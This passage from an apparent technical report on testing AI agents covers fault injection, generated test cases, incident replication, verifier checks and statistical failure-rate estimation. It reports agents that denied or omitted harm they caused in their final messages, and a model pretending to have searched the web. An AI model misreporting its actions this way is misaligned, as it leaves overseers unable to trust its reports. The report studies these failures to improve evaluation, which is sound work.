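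Relations between pieces of ordinary text are less exact, which leads to false alarms. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) applied 36 relations to three older models, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, in more than 561,000 test runs. In one example, random extra spaces in the input changed GPT-4o's answer from the correct "unknown" to "cirque". The relations failed in 18% of tests on average. When the researchers examined 937 of these failures by hand, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Physical relations such as equal energies should cause fewer false alarms, because they don't depend on whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) extends the method to reasoning agents, with seven changes that preserve a problem's meaning and one control that doesn't.

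### Injecting tool faults

To inject a fault, the tester places a program between the agent and its tools. The program normally passes everything through, but at a chosen call it returns something else, such as a timeout or half of the requested rows. The tester sets which tool fails, at which call, how, and for how long, then compares the run with a second one without the fault, as in *UndoBench*.

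The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as a good response. If a lasting fault makes the task impossible, the verifier should accept an honest report of failure. If another source has the data, the verifier should require the right answer. The error-recovery benchmarks described earlier differ on this point, which is one reason their scores are hard to compare.

Injected faults, such as a standard timeout message, are often easier to recognise than real ones, such as an empty organism field in a metabolic database. A laboratory can make its tests more realistic by replaying faulty responses from its own logs. The tester still chooses how often faults appear, so the results show how the agent handles a fault but not how often faults will occur in real use.

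### Generated edge cases

Language models can write test cases much faster than people, but many of those cases refer to things that don't exist. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) shows a request in which an earlier generator made up a booking number and used two airports outside the test airline's network. No agent could fulfil this request, so researchers would learn nothing from a failure.

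Their system, EDGEGEN, builds each case around written rules and real database rows. It needs the agent's tools, policy document and database. A language model first extracts rules that an observer could check, such as "confirm the customer's identity before changing a booking". The system then goes through five stages:

1. **Choose a workflow.** The system links two tools if one tool's output can serve as the other's input. A language model then picks a single tool, a chain or a branching sequence that fits the policy.
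2. **Choose the rules to test.** The system keeps the five most important rules, which gives at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations, including the empty one for an ordinary request. A language model removes combinations that contradict each other.
3. **Find matching data.** An agent queries the database for rows that make the scenario possible, such as a booking that is too old to cancel. If it finds none, the system picks a new workflow and new rules.
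4. **Write the case.** A language model writes the user's request and a list of statements about what a correct agent would do.
5. **Verify the case.** Database queries confirm that the names, numbers and other facts are real. A second check confirms that the tools and data allow the correct response. If either check fails, the system discards the case and starts again.

In one of the resulting cases, a customer wants to cancel and rebook, claiming that a flight has already left or been seriously disrupted, but the database lists the flight as available. To pass, the agent must look up the flight's status and not act on the customer's claim.

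Abichandani and colleagues used the cases mainly to improve agents. They generated 15 tasks for each of three benchmarks, which cover airline service, retail service and managing a device. GPT-5.4 attempted every task eight times, and the researchers trained six open-weight models on its successful runs. They tested the models on 10 to 15 human-written tasks per benchmark, giving partial credit for incomplete solutions. The average score rose in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Small models gained the most. On the airline tasks, Qwen2.5-3B's average score rose from 0.26 to 0.37, while Qwen3.5-35B's rose from 0.81 to 0.82.

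The cases can also help improve a harness without retraining the model. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 0.71 with the original harness, 0.80 after an automatic revision based on generated cases, and 0.83 after one based on human-written cases. More cases didn't always help. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on 60 generated tasks instead of 30, its score on human-written airline tasks fell from 0.80 to 0.70.

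A small audit raises doubts about using such cases as tests without human review. People examined 27 failed runs, 15 on the airline tasks and 12 on the device tasks, and found that 8 of the failures were not the agent's fault. Invalid tasks caused 6 of the 8 (4 airline and 2 device), invalid data caused one, and an error by the model that judged the runs caused the other.

Runs marked as successes were even less reliable. Only 6 of 10 airline successes and 4 of 10 device successes were valid. In the other ten, the statements were wrong or too loose, the judge made an error, or the task omitted necessary details. The samples are small, but they suggest that false passes can be at least as common as false failures, even though people tend to investigate only the failures.

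Mistakes in the extracted rules also produce invalid cases. About 95% of the extracted rules were correct when compared with lists that people made from the same policies, and they covered 92% of the rules on those lists. One incorrect rule limited customers to the free bag allowance, although the policy lets them buy extra bags for $50 each. An agent that correctly sold an extra bag would fail a test built on this rule.

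A laboratory could apply the same procedure to its own protocols and compound database. For example, the system could turn the rule "do not use this force field for molecules that contain metals" into a request about a metal complex in the database. However, EDGEGEN can't test a rule that is missing from its documents, so if the protocol doesn't mention spin multiplicity, the generated cases probably won't test it.

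### Reconstructed incidents

Real incidents contain hazards that test designers may not think of. Reports usually describe the damage well, but the stated cause may be a guess. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built a system called ROGUE-AI that tests the suspected cause. It rebuilds an incident offline in two versions, one with the suspected hazard and a control that should differ only in lacking it. Agents run several times in both. The estimated effect of the hazard is

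P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed).

In one incident, an agent reorganised a folder that was synchronised with an online service. Some of the files were empty placeholders for documents stored only online. The agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals, which destroyed the documents. When the researchers rebuilt this case, GPT-5.6-sol in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code both lost the files in all three of their runs, but lost none in the control runs. The same thing could happen to a folder of instrument data.

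The researchers collected 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and compared them with more detailed sources. They corrected 76 and found two that their sources contradicted. From the eligible incidents they built 108 replications, some of which covered the same incident. Five models ran each version three times, and a program checked the files, databases and messages afterwards for harm.

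Of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside demonstrations and evaluations, 62 had no attacker. In these, the agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database shared with the live site, an inbox too long for the agent's context, or an amount in the wrong unit. Not all 62 became tests, and 48 of the 108 replications have no attacker. The table shows how often the five models caused harm in those 48, and in the ten replications in which the agent acted on a wrong target, such as the wrong file, amount or unit.

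| Model | No attacker, hazard present | No attacker, hazard removed | Wrong target, hazard present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 0% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 1% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 1% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 0% | 21% |

The low rates in the controls are good evidence that the hazards caused most of the harm. But in seven other replications, the controls differed from the incident in more than the hazard, so something else may have caused part of the effect.

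In the wrong-unit incident, an agent sent someone cryptocurrency worth about $441,000 instead of 4 SOL, a far smaller sum. None of the five models repeated this mistake, and GPT-5.6-luna avoided it in 60 further runs, but Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, did repeat it. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that current agents handle units well in scientific software, where the unit may not appear in anything the model can read.

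Wang and colleagues report that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 96 of the 108 replications (89%). The five models caused harm at least once in 57 of these. Older or weaker models reproduced another 23, and the remaining 16 worked only after changes to the set-up, such as more turns or product details that the report had left out. The 89% is therefore not a failure rate for current agents. Across all 108 replications, the five models caused harm in 18–33% of runs with the hazard present.

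All five models are weaker than the best models of December 2026. On 63 of the replications, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15–35% for the five older models. It also did not repeat the earlier error of losing the placeholder files.

Differences between the replicated incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. This fits the earlier evidence that different models fail on the same tasks. The details of the reconstruction also affected the results. When GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the original versions, the overall rate of harm was about the same, but the two versions gave the same result for only 6 incidents. A single reconstruction is therefore weak evidence about a particular incident.

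A replication can also test a remedy. For each model, the researchers chose 7 to 11 replications in which it had usually caused harm, and added a note after every tool output. The models caused harm in 83–98% of runs with a neutral note and in 58–82% with a note that stated the hazard. When the note also described the consequence, such as "the tests delete the production database", harm fell to 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the others. Labelling search results as unreliable barely helped in the study by Yang and colleagues, so a specific warning may work better than a general one, although writing it requires knowing the hazard.

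Public incidents are a poor guide to silent failures, because people report only the failures they notice. Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 eligible incidents, and none of the ten settings in the catalogue is a laboratory. A laboratory can rebuild its own incidents, because its trajectories contain the earlier messages and tool outputs. Some replications of public incidents failed mainly because the reports lacked this information. For the two samples labelled "March control", the laboratory would build one version with the duplicate label and one with unique labels.

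### Checking the test

A faulty test can understate an agent's ability. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed failure verdicts from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% were wrong (95% confidence interval 10–22%). In most of these cases the evaluator rejected acceptable work, and in the rest the task was broken.

Before testing an agent, the tester should confirm that a reference solution passes. For oxygen, the reference solution could be a script that requests a multiplicity of 3 and submits the energy. If the script fails, the verifier may be too strict or the environment may have changed. Buchanan and colleagues used this check to find tasks that had broken since release, because cheaper language models disagreed about which tasks were broken. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) adds that an accepted alternative spelling must pass too. For example,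 a verifier that accepts `CC(=O)[O-]` for acetate should also accept `[O-]C(C)=O`.

A test must fail an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes one that counted an empty response as a success. This can easily happen when the agent should refuse, because refusing and doing nothing both leave the database unchanged. For every refusal task, *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) therefore includes a run that changes nothing but never refuses, and the verifier must reject it. In the KEGG example, the agent should pass only if it reports that it can't colour the map.

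An expert also has to confirm that the case could occur. A program can check that a generated molecule has valid notation, but not that a chemist would ever ask about it. Language models are not yet a good substitute for this review. In a trial, ROGUE-AI's model reviews and automatic checks rejected all 8 faulty replications but also 11 of 18 sound ones. For scientific tasks, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) starts from published results that people have reproduced.

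A verifier can meet all these conditions and still accept a wrong number, so it also needs to be tested on near misses. For oxygen, it must reject the energy at a multiplicity of 1. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made near misses by removing the last database change from an agent's run, dropping a line from a correct program or corrupting one output file. They also deleted individual checks from a verifier to see whether any of their trial results would reveal that a check was missing. Expert review can miss such gaps. Developers had screened the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, yet Zhang and colleagues cite a later finding that 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

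The simulated tools need checking too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) looks for tools in test environments that ignore an argument or carry out only part of an action. For example, if a simulated energy calculator ignores the charge, the test can't distinguish an agent that sets the charge correctly from one that doesn't.

### Programs and model judges

A program can check a number, a file or a database row, and it gives the same verdict every time. It works best when the result has a fixed form. Its main weakness is that it may reject a valid answer its writer didn't foresee. A language model can judge free text, for example to check whether an agent clearly warned the user about missing data, but it makes errors and may make the same ones as the agent.

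The evidence given to a grader matters as much as the type of grader. In ROGUE-AI, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. A judge given only the final messages would have missed many failures. The verifiers that Veritas generates therefore rely on the final state of the files or database over anything the agent wrote, wherever that state can settle the question.

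A model judge also depends on its instructions. Of the ten EDGEGEN successes that did not hold up, four were due to faulty statements, three to missing task details, and three to the judge itself, so a better judge would have left most of these problems in place.

Language models can also write the verifier, a program that then runs without a model. Veritas does this from the task description and the initial files, without seeing a solution. When it used GLM-5.2, its verifiers agreed well with checked official verdicts on customer service tasks (kappa of 0.79) but only moderately on scientific tasks (0.55). Across the systems that Zhang and colleagues compared, the finished verifiers rejected correct work more often than they accepted wrong work. An expert should therefore check a generated verifier, especially its rejections, before a laboratory relies on it.

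For most technical tasks, it makes sense to have a program check the values and files and a model judge only what the agent told the user. People should then review a sample of passes as well as failures.

### What developers test

Agent developers rarely test this thoroughly. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 popular open-source agent projects as of May 2026.

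| Kind of test in the project | Share of the 157 projects |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests, such as whether arguments parse correctly | 87.3% |
| Tests of security or safety limits | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 49.7% |
| Tests against prompt injection and similar attacks | 5.1% |

About half of the projects therefore had no visible test of how the agent behaves when the model chooses the actions. The study recorded whether such tests existed, but didn't measure whether they worked. It had no separate category for rare but harmless inputs, such as a charged molecule or a truncated file. Only 14 of the projects were agents for a specific field, and companies may run tests that don't appear in a public repository.

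Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured how well the existing tests work in ten large open-source agents. They focused on harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and runs it. The projects' own tests executed 44% of these lines on average. The researchers then planted small faults in the code, a method called mutation testing, and 34% of the faults made a test fail.

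Individual agents differed widely from these averages. In Kimi Code, a coding agent, the tests executed 93% of these lines and caught 71% of the planted faults. In RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research and development, the figures were 5% and 4%, and in GPT Researcher, which writes research reports, they were 11% and 4%. Two research agents are too few to represent research software in general, but a laboratory that adopts an open-source agent can't assume its developers have tested the harness well.

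Automatic test generation can narrow this gap. Xiong and colleagues built a generator that accounts for how the parts of a harness should interact. It found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the ten agents, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by publication. Its tests also detected 43 of 250 older bugs, compared with 2 for the best competing generator. These tests detect faults in the software around the model. They can't show whether the model will choose the right multiplicity for oxygen, because that requires checking its choice against the correct chemical answer.

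## Estimating the failure rate in deployment from tests

Suppose a laboratory tests its chemistry agent on 100 neutral organic molecules, 100 charged molecules and 100 metal complexes. The agent fails on 3, 20 and 60 of them respectively, or about 28% of all the tests. The laboratory's chemists will see a much lower failure rate, because nine in ten of their requests concern neutral molecules. The 28% figure depends mainly on how many cases of each kind the testers included, and adding more metal complexes would raise it even if the agent stayed the same.

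### Weighting the strata

If stratum *h* makes up a share *w*ₕ of real requests and the agent fails on a fraction *f*ₕ of it, the failure rate in deployment is

*F* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ.

Suppose three strata make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the inputs in deployment, and the agent fails on 3%, 20% and 60% of the test cases in them, respectively. The estimated failure rate in deployment is then 0.90 × 0.03 + 0.08 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 5.5%. This estimate is accurate only if the test cases in each stratum resemble the ones that chemists will send. If the testers picked the metal complexes in the third stratum because earlier agents had failed on them, 60% is too high, and the weights don't correct for that.

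The standard error of *F* is the square root of the sum of *w*ₕ²*f*ₕ(1 − *f*ₕ)/*n*ₕ, where *n*ₕ is the number of tests in stratum *h*. Here it is about 1.6 percentage points, and the neutral molecules contribute 95% of the variance. The laboratory can therefore estimate the overall rate more precisely by running more tests on neutral molecules, but it needs more tests on metal complexes to find out how the agent handles them.

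Each stratum's share of requests is often less certain than its failure rate. If four of the last 200 requests concerned metal complexes, their true share could be from about 0.5% to 5%. If the other two strata keep their usual proportion to each other, the overall failure rate then lies between 4.7% and 7.2%, even if all three measured failure rates are exactly right.

The assumed mix of questions can affect the estimated failure rate more than the choice of model does. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites scores for GPT-4o, an older model, of 90.9% and 55.2% on two reading tests. If nine in ten of a user's questions resemble the easier test and the rest resemble the harder one, the model would answer 87% correctly, compared with 59% if the proportions were reversed. The scores come from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability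 Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which had no usage data and so based its assumed usage shares on benchmark sizes.

An untested stratum could have a failure rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, so it widens the range of possible overall rates by its share of requests. If the laboratory had never tested the agent on metal complexes and they made up 2% of requests, the overall rate would lie between 4.3% and 6.3%. This calculation works only if someone knows that the stratum exists.

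### Replaying real requests

A developer with records of past use can sample from them instead of guessing how common each kind of input is. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. They compared this method with testing on a set of hard prompts that had caused misbehaviour before.

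For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases. For the same categories, the hard prompts predicted it correctly in 54% of cases, little better than chance. However, for GPT-5.4 the replay was no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

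The largest error was in predicting how often a model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the test environment and the real one, not to a change in what users asked.

Agents make replaying harder because files and databases have changed since the original run, and an untested agent shouldn't act on live systems. In a trial with roughly 120,000 trajectories of the coding agent Codex, a language model simulated the tools. It could consult the original trajectory, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. When a GPT-5.4 judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.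 When the simulator lacked those aids, the judge chose the simulated run in only 11.6% of pairs. A language model can't simulate a quantum chemistry program because it would have to invent the energy, but a laboratory can usually run the real program again on a copy of the input.

### The rule of three

A run of tests without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, then *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

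(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 such tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal version of this rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

The bound applies only to the mix of cases in the test. A random sample of 300 requests contains about six metal complexes, and six successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% on them. An agent that failed on 39% of metal complexes and on nothing else would fail on 0.8% of all requests, which is within the overall bound.

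Passing every test is also weak evidence that a rare failure has become rarer. Kaur compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A run of 520 successes is only 1.3 times as probable at the lower rate. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two thousand outputs per model typically contained no failure, so they did not show whether fine-tuning had made failures less common.

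### Tests that fail together

The rule of three assumes independent tests. Suppose instead that the 300 tests consist of 30 molecules with ten requests each, and that an agent that fails on one request about a molecule is likely to fail on the others. With groups of *m* tests and a correlation *ρ* between two results in the same group, the effective sample size is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

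If *ρ* is 0, every test counts in full, but if *ρ* is 1, all ten requests about a molecule succeed or fail together and count as a single test. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 tests count as about 55 independent ones (300/5.5), and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

More requests about the same 30 molecules would barely help. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches 60, the number of groups divided by *ρ*, so even a thousand requests per molecule would leave the bound at 5%. Testing 300 different molecules with one request each would bring the bound back to 1%, provided that they don't share another source of failure.

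The correlation can come from the shared causes of failure described earlier, such as one unusual property or one faulty tool. It can also come from the tests, if a tester made ten requests from one template or checked them with one faulty verifier. If every test uses the same faulty tool, even the 30 groups aren't independent.

A set of tests without failures gives no information about *ρ*, so the estimate has to come from elsewhere, such as an earlier version of the agent that failed more often. For repeated attempts at the same tasks, *ρ* follows from the average success rate *s* and pass^2, the probability of succeeding twice in a row:

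*ρ* = (pass^2 − *s*²) / (*s*(1 − *s*)).

An agent with a success rate of 80% and a pass^2 of 72% has an intraclass correlation *ρ* of (0.72 − 0.64)/0.16 = 0.5. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses *ρ* to separate differences between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on each task. Without an estimate of *ρ*, the cautious choice is to count each group as one test, which gives a bound of 10% on the failure rate for 30 groups.

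*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same item ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 among the ratings. The ten ratings therefore gave only about as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The study measured judgements of text rather than agent runs.

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a chemistry pipeline that is closer to the laboratory's situation. It takes a SMILES string and returns the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for the substance. The team tested the last step, in which a model reads saved images of the agency's web page. Three models each processed nine substances, ten times per substance.

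| Model | Failed runs | Substances with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 1 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 3 of 9 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B ran ten times on each of nine substances. It failed every time on three of them and never on the other six, so the 90 runs give no more information about new substances than one run per substance would. GPT-5-mini had no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.3% on its failure rate if all 90 runs count, but an exact calculation for nine substances gives 28%. Tunctürk and colleagues used a Bayesian method, and their highest estimate for GPT-5-mini rose similarly, from 3.6% to 33.5%, when they counted substances instead of runs.

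The nine substances were a convenience sample, and the usage shares were assumed to be 20% of requests for substances with one hazard statement and 80% for substances with several. For a system in which the three models vote, letting the first share vary from 5% to 35% widened the range from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Both figures were calculated as if the runs were independent. Treating substances, rather than runs, as the independent units widened the range to about 36 points, so the small number of substances mattered far more here than the uncertain shares.

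### The worst of many strata

A laboratory that divides its tests into many strata will be tempted to report the worst one. Suppose it has 40 strata with 25 tests each, and the agent's true failure rate is 10% in every one. A particular stratum shows six or more failures with a probability of only 3.3%. The probability that at least one of the 40 does is

1 − (1 − 0.033)⁴⁰ ≈ 74%.

The laboratory would then probably report that its agent fails on 24% or more of, say, sulfur compounds, even though they are no harder than anything else. There is also a probability of about 95% that at least one stratum shows no failures by luck, and someone may conclude that the agent is safe to use there.

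One remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more strata. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm by 40, the number of strata, so a stratum is flagged only if a failure count that high would occur by chance less than 0.125% of the time. In this example, that takes nine failures in 25 tests. Another remedy is to run 25 new tests in the suspicious stratum. If its true failure rate is 10%, it will show six or more failures again only 3.3% of the time.

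*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turned the second idea into a full procedure for teams that use one set of tests both to choose the best agent design and to look for the kinds of task on which that design loses its advantage. Both steps select extreme results, which may be due to noise.

1. **Split the tasks.** Half go into a discovery set and half into a confirmation set. All runs of one task stay together, because they aren't independent.
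2. **Search the discovery set.** The team picks the best design. It then looks for a rule that gives more weight to certain tasks and shrinks the design's advantage the most. The rule may use only facts available before the run, such as the length of the request or the tools it needs.
3. **Reject fragile rules.** A rule fails if a handful of tasks carry most of the weight. The team also repeats the search on resampled discovery tasks and measures how much the chosen rule changes.
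4. **Freeze the rule and test it.** The team applies it unchanged to the confirmation tasks and compares the same designs again. The error bounds cover all planned claims together, so a team can't gain by testing ten claims and reporting one.
5. **Report every planned claim.** Each one is confirmed, not confirmed or infeasible, or the team abstains because the rule was unstable.

The researchers applied the procedure to 80 customer service tasks from τ-bench. With Qwen3-8B, an agent that plans its steps and checks them with a second model call beat a simple agent by 3.75 percentage points on the discovery tasks but had no advantage on the confirmation tasks. A similar test with Qwen2.5-7B also failed to confirm an advantage. Without the confirmation half of the tasks, the researchers might have adopted a slower and more expensive design for no benefit.

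These results don't show that the designs are equally good. Xu and colleagues simulated a ten-point weakness and found that a test the size of theirs, with 40 confirmation tasks, would detect it only about 4% of the time. With 200 tasks and the weights spread over more of them, the figure rose to 40%. Guarding against selection therefore takes many more tasks than most technical benchmarks have, and rerunning the same tasks doesn't make up for the shortage.

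### Failure types that no test has shown

A team can fix the failures it has seen, so it may care most about the chance that the next run will show a new type of failure. An estimate of this chance from the 1950s, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 500 runs produced 12 types of failure and five of these appeared only once, the chance is about 5/500, or 1%.

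Teams rarely fix the number of runs in advance. They test until the results look good, which favours stopping after a lucky streak. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derived an upper bound on the chance of seeing a new type of failure. The bound remains valid at 95% confidence however often the team checks it. They tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, in which a GPT-5.6 model had identified the failures and a clustering program had sorted them into 538 types. The bound took about 3,000 sessions on average to fall below 10%.

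The result depends on how finely the team divides failures into types. With 20 broad types instead of 538, new types would soon stop appearing. As Li and colleagues point out, the bound also does not measure how severe the failures are. The team can adjust the bound for a test mix that differs from real use, but only if they know both mixes and the tests include some of every kind of request.

### Forecasting the worst inputs

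Some failures are so rare that they will probably appear only after deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast them from near misses. A request that produces an acceptable answer today may still have a 1% chance of producing a bad one, and these probabilities contain more information than a list of passes. The method works as follows:

1. **Sample requests.** The tester draws *m* requests, for example 1,000, from the same distribution as in deployment.
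2. **Measure each request's risk.** For every request, the tester estimates the probability *p* that the model produces the unwanted output. This takes either many repeated answers or the model's own token probabilities for one specific bad answer.
3. **Convert the risks to scores.** The score is *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out the small probabilities.
4. **Fit a line to the top ten.** The *i*-th highest score stands for the fraction *S* = *i*/(*m* + 1) of requests that are at least as risky. The tester fits ln *S* = *aψ* + *b* to the ten highest scores.
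5. **Extend the line.** Among *n* requests in deployment, the riskiest should have a score near the value that one request in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* = 1/*n* gives *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.
6. **Convert back.** The forecast risk is *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

Suppose the line has a slope *a* of −2 and gives a score of −1 for one request in 1,000, which corresponds to a 6.6% probability of failure. For one request in 100,000, the line gives a score of 1.30, which corresponds to a 76% probability. A test of 1,000 requests might therefore show no failures, while a deployment with 100,000 requests would contain a request that fails about three times out of four.

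The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values such as record floods. For many distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of values above a high threshold falls almost linearly as the threshold rises. The forecast is for the riskiest request, not the average failure rate, although Jones and colleagues also used the fitted tail to estimate the chance of at least one failure in *n* requests.

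The researchers tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and related models, mostly by measuring how likely a model was to write a particular harmful sentence about making a dangerous substance. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all set-ups for forecasting the worst request, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

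These estimates assume that the tests contain the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. If one request in 500 concerns a metal complex, a test of 100 requests has an 82% chance of containing none, while 10,000 requests in deployment contain about 20. When the test has none, the ten highest scores all come from organic molecules, and the line shows only how risky the worst organic molecule will be.

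Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) proved in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast failure rate is lower when a kind of input is missing from the test. To study this effect, they set up a game in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The forecasts were too low, as intended.

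The method also failed on real prompts. For user messages marked as toxic, the researchers forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The researchers had not excluded any kind of prompt from these tests, so part of the error may come from a tail that curves upward instead of following a straight line.

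Their remedy is to train the model until its risks do follow the line. In the password game, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. But the training needs risk scores for large sets of tasks, including rare kinds, and a laboratory that already had those scores could measure the failures directly.

Many silent failures in technical work have no near misses to learn from. An agent that leaves the spin multiplicity at its default gets ethanol, benzene and nitrogen right every time but oxygen wrong every time. However many ordinary molecules the tester scores, the highest risks will be close to zero, and extrapolating from them will not predict the failure on oxygen.

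### Importance sampling

The weighted sum over strata is a simple form of importance sampling, which draws rare cases more often than they occur and then gives them less weight. In the example with 300 tests, metal complexes made up a third of the tests but 2% of real requests, so each failure on a metal complex counts as 0.02/0.333 = 0.06 of a failure. This method works for any agent because the tester changes only which inputs the agent gets.

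The same idea can apply to the model's random choices on a single request. The tester builds an altered model that fails more often, collects *k* outputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ from it, and estimates the original model's failure rate as

(1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*x*ᵢ) *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *h* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities of that output under the original and the altered model. Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one gives it once in ten. Among 500 outputs from the altered model, about 50 are bad, and each has a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. With 500 outputs from the original model, the tester would probably have seen no failure at all.

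In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the altered models by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. Their estimates of how often the model gives harmful answers matched those from ordinary sampling, but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many outputs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed the model's weights instead. They estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion, but only on GPT-2 Small and a small version of Gemma 2.

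An estimate for one request doesn't carry over to similar ones. When Angell and colleagues reworded harmful questions without trying to trick the model, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. Even a precise estimate for one wording therefore doesn't give the failure rate in deployment, which also depends on the wordings users choose.

This weighting is harder to use with agents because their runs can be long. A trajectory's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the altered model makes each of 100 choices 10% more likely, the weight is 1/1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 1/14,000. If it makes each choice 10% less likely, the weight is about 38,000, and a single such run can outweigh all the others. Yang and colleagues describe this instability as a central problem for long outputs, and an agent run with dozens of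 tool calls can be far longer than the texts they studied.

The tools' responses complicate the formula less, because both models face the same tools and the probability of each response cancels out of the ratio. But rare tool faults stay rare, because changing the model doesn't make the database fail more often. The tester also needs token probabilities from both models, which rules out most commercial models. The runs need an isolated environment because they give a model built to fail access to real tools.

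*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model instead of an altered one, and repeatedly shifts sampling effort towards unfinished outputs that look more likely to end in the failure. With an agent, continuing one unfinished run in several ways would mean copying its files and databases each time.

### Text output or tool use

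| Method | What researchers tested it on | Tool-using agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying past requests (Williams and colleagues) | ChatGPT conversations and about 120,000 Codex trajectories | Yes, with simulated tools for Codex |
| Selection-aware stress testing (Xu and colleagues) | 80 customer service tasks, two small models | Yes |
| Bound on new failure types (Li and colleagues) | About 5,000 coding sessions | Yes, from recorded sessions |
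| Weighted strata with uncertain shares (Tunctürk and colleagues) | Hazard statements for nine substances | Only one step, on saved pages |
| Tail forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Written answers and multiple-choice questions | No |
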